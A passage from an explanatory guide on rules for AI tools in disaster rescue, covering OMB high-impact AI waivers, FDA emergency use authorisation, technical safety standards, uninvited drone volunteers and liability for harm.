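The memorandum's strictest duties apply to *high-impact* AI. According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A detector that decides which blocks crews skip would meet this definition, but one that only adds marks to a search of every block might not.

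Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards, and had 365 days to document compliance, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists further duties, including training, safeguards that let people intervene, and a way for those affected to appeal. An appeal is unlikely to help someone awaiting rescue on a roof, but a family could use it to request a review of the search.

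An agency must stop or pause high-impact AI that doesn't comply, unless its Chief AI Officer waives a requirement. The officer must find in writing that, for that particular system and use, meeting the requirement would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The first ground resembles the break-even rule, since both depend on whether requiring the safeguard would do more harm than going without it. The agency must track its waivers, report them to OMB and publish them with a justification.

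This procedure does not suit decisions that must be made within ten minutes. An agency that expects to need a waiver should draft the request before flood season and attach the test report, so that the officer only has to judge the day's circumstances.

### Emergency use authorisation for medical products

A robot that measures casualties' pulses to help medics treat them probably counts as a medical device under US law, and would normally need FDA clearance or approval. Under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can instead grant an *emergency use authorisation*.

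The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorisations. The FDA then has to conclude that the threat can cause serious or life-threatening illness, that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate, approved and available alternative exists. "May be effective" is a much lower standard than the FDA normally applies, but the agency must still consider all the available scientific evidence, including controlled trials if there are any.

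For civilian emergencies, the declaration must be based on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, a category that includes epidemics. An ordinary flood, earthquake or wildfire doesn't qualify, however many people it injures. A team therefore can't rely on such a declaration to use an uncleared triage robot in most of the disasters it attends.

The FDA has used the power for predictive software. In June 2020 it authorised CLEWICU, which estimates which intensive care patients are likely to deteriorate, for use during the COVID-19 pandemic. The maker obtained ordinary clearance the following year. This was a good use of an exception, because the tool became available sooner and still went through the normal process.

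An authorisation lasts until the declaration behind it ends or the FDA revokes it, which the agency may do if the conditions for issuing it no longer hold. Many COVID-19 authorisations remained in force after the public health emergency expired in May 2023 because they rested on a separate declaration.

### The three exceptions compared

| | EU AI Act | M-25-21 waiver | FDA emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
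| Who grants it | Market surveillance authority; civil protection may start first and ask later | The agency's own Chief AI Officer | FDA, after a declaration by the health secretary |
| On what grounds | Exceptional reasons, such as protecting life | Written finding that compliance would add risk or block critical work | Product may be effective, benefits outweigh risks, no adequate alternative |
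| How long | Set by Article 46, not by the recital | While the written finding holds | While the declaration lasts |
| What ends it | Set by Article 46, not by the recital | The officer revokes it | End of the declaration, or revocation |

Of these tests, only the FDA's depends directly on whether something adequate already exists. The rules for unproven treatments in outbreaks include the same condition. The waiver's main weakness is that the officer who grants it works for the agency that wants to use the tool. Publishing the justification only partly offsets this, because outsiders may not read it until long after the search.

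Valid permission to use a tool doesn't mean it will work in today's rain. The team's go and stop criteria apply whether or not there is a legal exception.

### What technical standards offer

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a monitor braking a drone before it hits a power line. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how AI can be used in such equipment. It sorts AI technology into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI they can cover only with extra measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are yet known. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that helps engineers design one.

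That helps a team see where its evidence is weak. Engineers can use familiar methods to check a short program that compares a picture's age with a limit, but not a neural network that looks for people. However, a technical report contains no requirements, so a vendor can't comply with it. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply them, along with guidance and worked examples.

IEEE 7009 (2024) provides methods for building and testing fail-safe mechanisms, which bring an autonomous or semi-autonomous system to a safe state when something goes wrong. A rescue team that follows it still needs its own fallback for the search.

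In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies and their partners in several countries published guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. They ask operators to understand the AI, establish whether they need it, assign responsibility for it, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions. A flood team should take that warning seriously if anyone proposes connecting a chatbot to a dam's gates, but the guidance was written for plants with permanent staff and known equipment, which a riverbank does not have.

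These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. None of them sets an acceptable miss rate for a person detector or specifies who may launch one, so a buyer who writes "must comply with IEEE 7009" into a contract should also add the team's own thresholds.

### Fire services and humanitarian organisations

Fire services have more settled rules for drones than for the software that interprets drone images. The US standard NFPA 2400 covers how a public safety agency should organise a drone programme, qualify its pilots and maintain the aircraft. An agency could meet the standard while using untested software to interpret the images.

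Drone flights need separate permission to use the airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often restricts flights over a disaster, and it has an expedited process for approving drones that support the emergency response. The approval concerns the danger to other aircraft, so it does not mean the FAA has endorsed the detector on board.

Humanitarian organisations also worry that information about people in danger can endanger them further. A map that guides a relief convoy to families sheltering in a school could also guide an armed group to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted an AI policy in 2024 that builds on its existing principles of doing no harm and protecting personal data. In a conflict, the team should decide who may see the pictures and when to delete them before the drone takes off. Deleting pictures can conflict with the advice to keep the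 originals for later tests. An organisation might keep only pictures without people or identifiable places, but it would then have a less complete record of what the AI tool missed.

### The uninvited volunteer

After a large disaster, some people with new tools turn up to help without being asked, which emergency managers call *self-deployment*. Robin Murphy, a roboticist who has taken robots to disasters since the World Trade Center attack in 2001, has long advised against it. The rescue robotics centre she helped build works at the request of the responsible agencies.

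The plainest reason for these rules is the risk of collision. In January 2025, a privately flown drone struck a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, making a hole in its wing and putting it out of service for several days. The pilot was using the drone to look at the fire damage, but the collision would have done the same harm if the pilot had been trying to help.

Useful information can also do harm if nobody has planned for it. Suppose a volunteer sends the flood commander 60 pictures marked by an unknown detector. Reviewing them at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, and the commander doesn't know the miss rate, the flying height or whether the positions are right. Ignoring them might leave someone on a roof. The volunteer has in effect imposed the cost *C* of the break-even rule on a team that never agreed to it.

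A request from the responsible agency changes this, because the volunteer then has a supervisor and a defined job, and other aircraft and crews know the volunteer is there. It can also settle who is liable. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement among US states, personnel sent at another state's request count as that state's agents for liability purposes, a status that volunteers who arrive without a request do not have.

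A ban on uninvited help could lead to deaths when an agency is slow and a volunteer has the only working drone for miles. Anyone who sees a person in danger should still report it by the usual emergency number. Volunteers can reduce the risk by approaching the agency before a disaster, since a tool that would help in one was usually ready to demonstrate a month earlier. They can bring the one-page job definition and the test report to an exercise, and the agency can then put the team on a call-out list. Vendors who offer free trials in the middle of a flood should meet the same conditions.

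### Who answers for harm

A vendor, an agency and an operator can all contribute to the same death, and the law divides responsibility differently by jurisdiction. In the EU, a revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence, but must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts may presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

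That link is hard to show when the tool fails to detect someone. If the detector misses a man who then drowns, the flood killed him, and his family would have to argue that crews would otherwise have reached him in time. That argument depends on the baseline, which therefore matters in court as well as in the field.

An agency can also take on the vendor's duties, because under the AI Act an organisation that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A fire service that adapts a general chatbot to rank emergency calls could therefore have a provider's duties but no right to the chatbot's documentation, so it should read the supplier's terms before adapting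 it.

In the United States, people generally can't sue the federal government over policy judgements, such as whether to adopt a detector. They have a better chance if an employee broke a fixed instruction. This gives agencies a legal reason to keep their stop cards vague, but it is a poor reason because vague cards make deaths more likely.

Blame tends to fall on the person using the tool, even when they had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. It is fairer to divide blame by how much control each person had. For each invented case below, the middle column gives a judgement about who should answer first, but it doesn't describe any country's law.

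| What went wrong | Who should answer first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An unannounced update at noon raises the miss rate | Vendor | Nobody else could have known |
| The detector runs in heavy rain because the card names no one to stop it | Agency | It wrote the card |
| The operator approves marks at a glance with 40 waiting | Agency | It gave one person more work than fits in an hour |
| A trained operator with time to act ignores a frozen picture | Operator | The limit was clear and the means to stop were at hand |

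An inquiry can make these distinctions only if it has the team's log and pictures. The agency should make sure the contract gives it the right to keep both, because otherwise the main evidence may be the operator's memory of a stressful incident.
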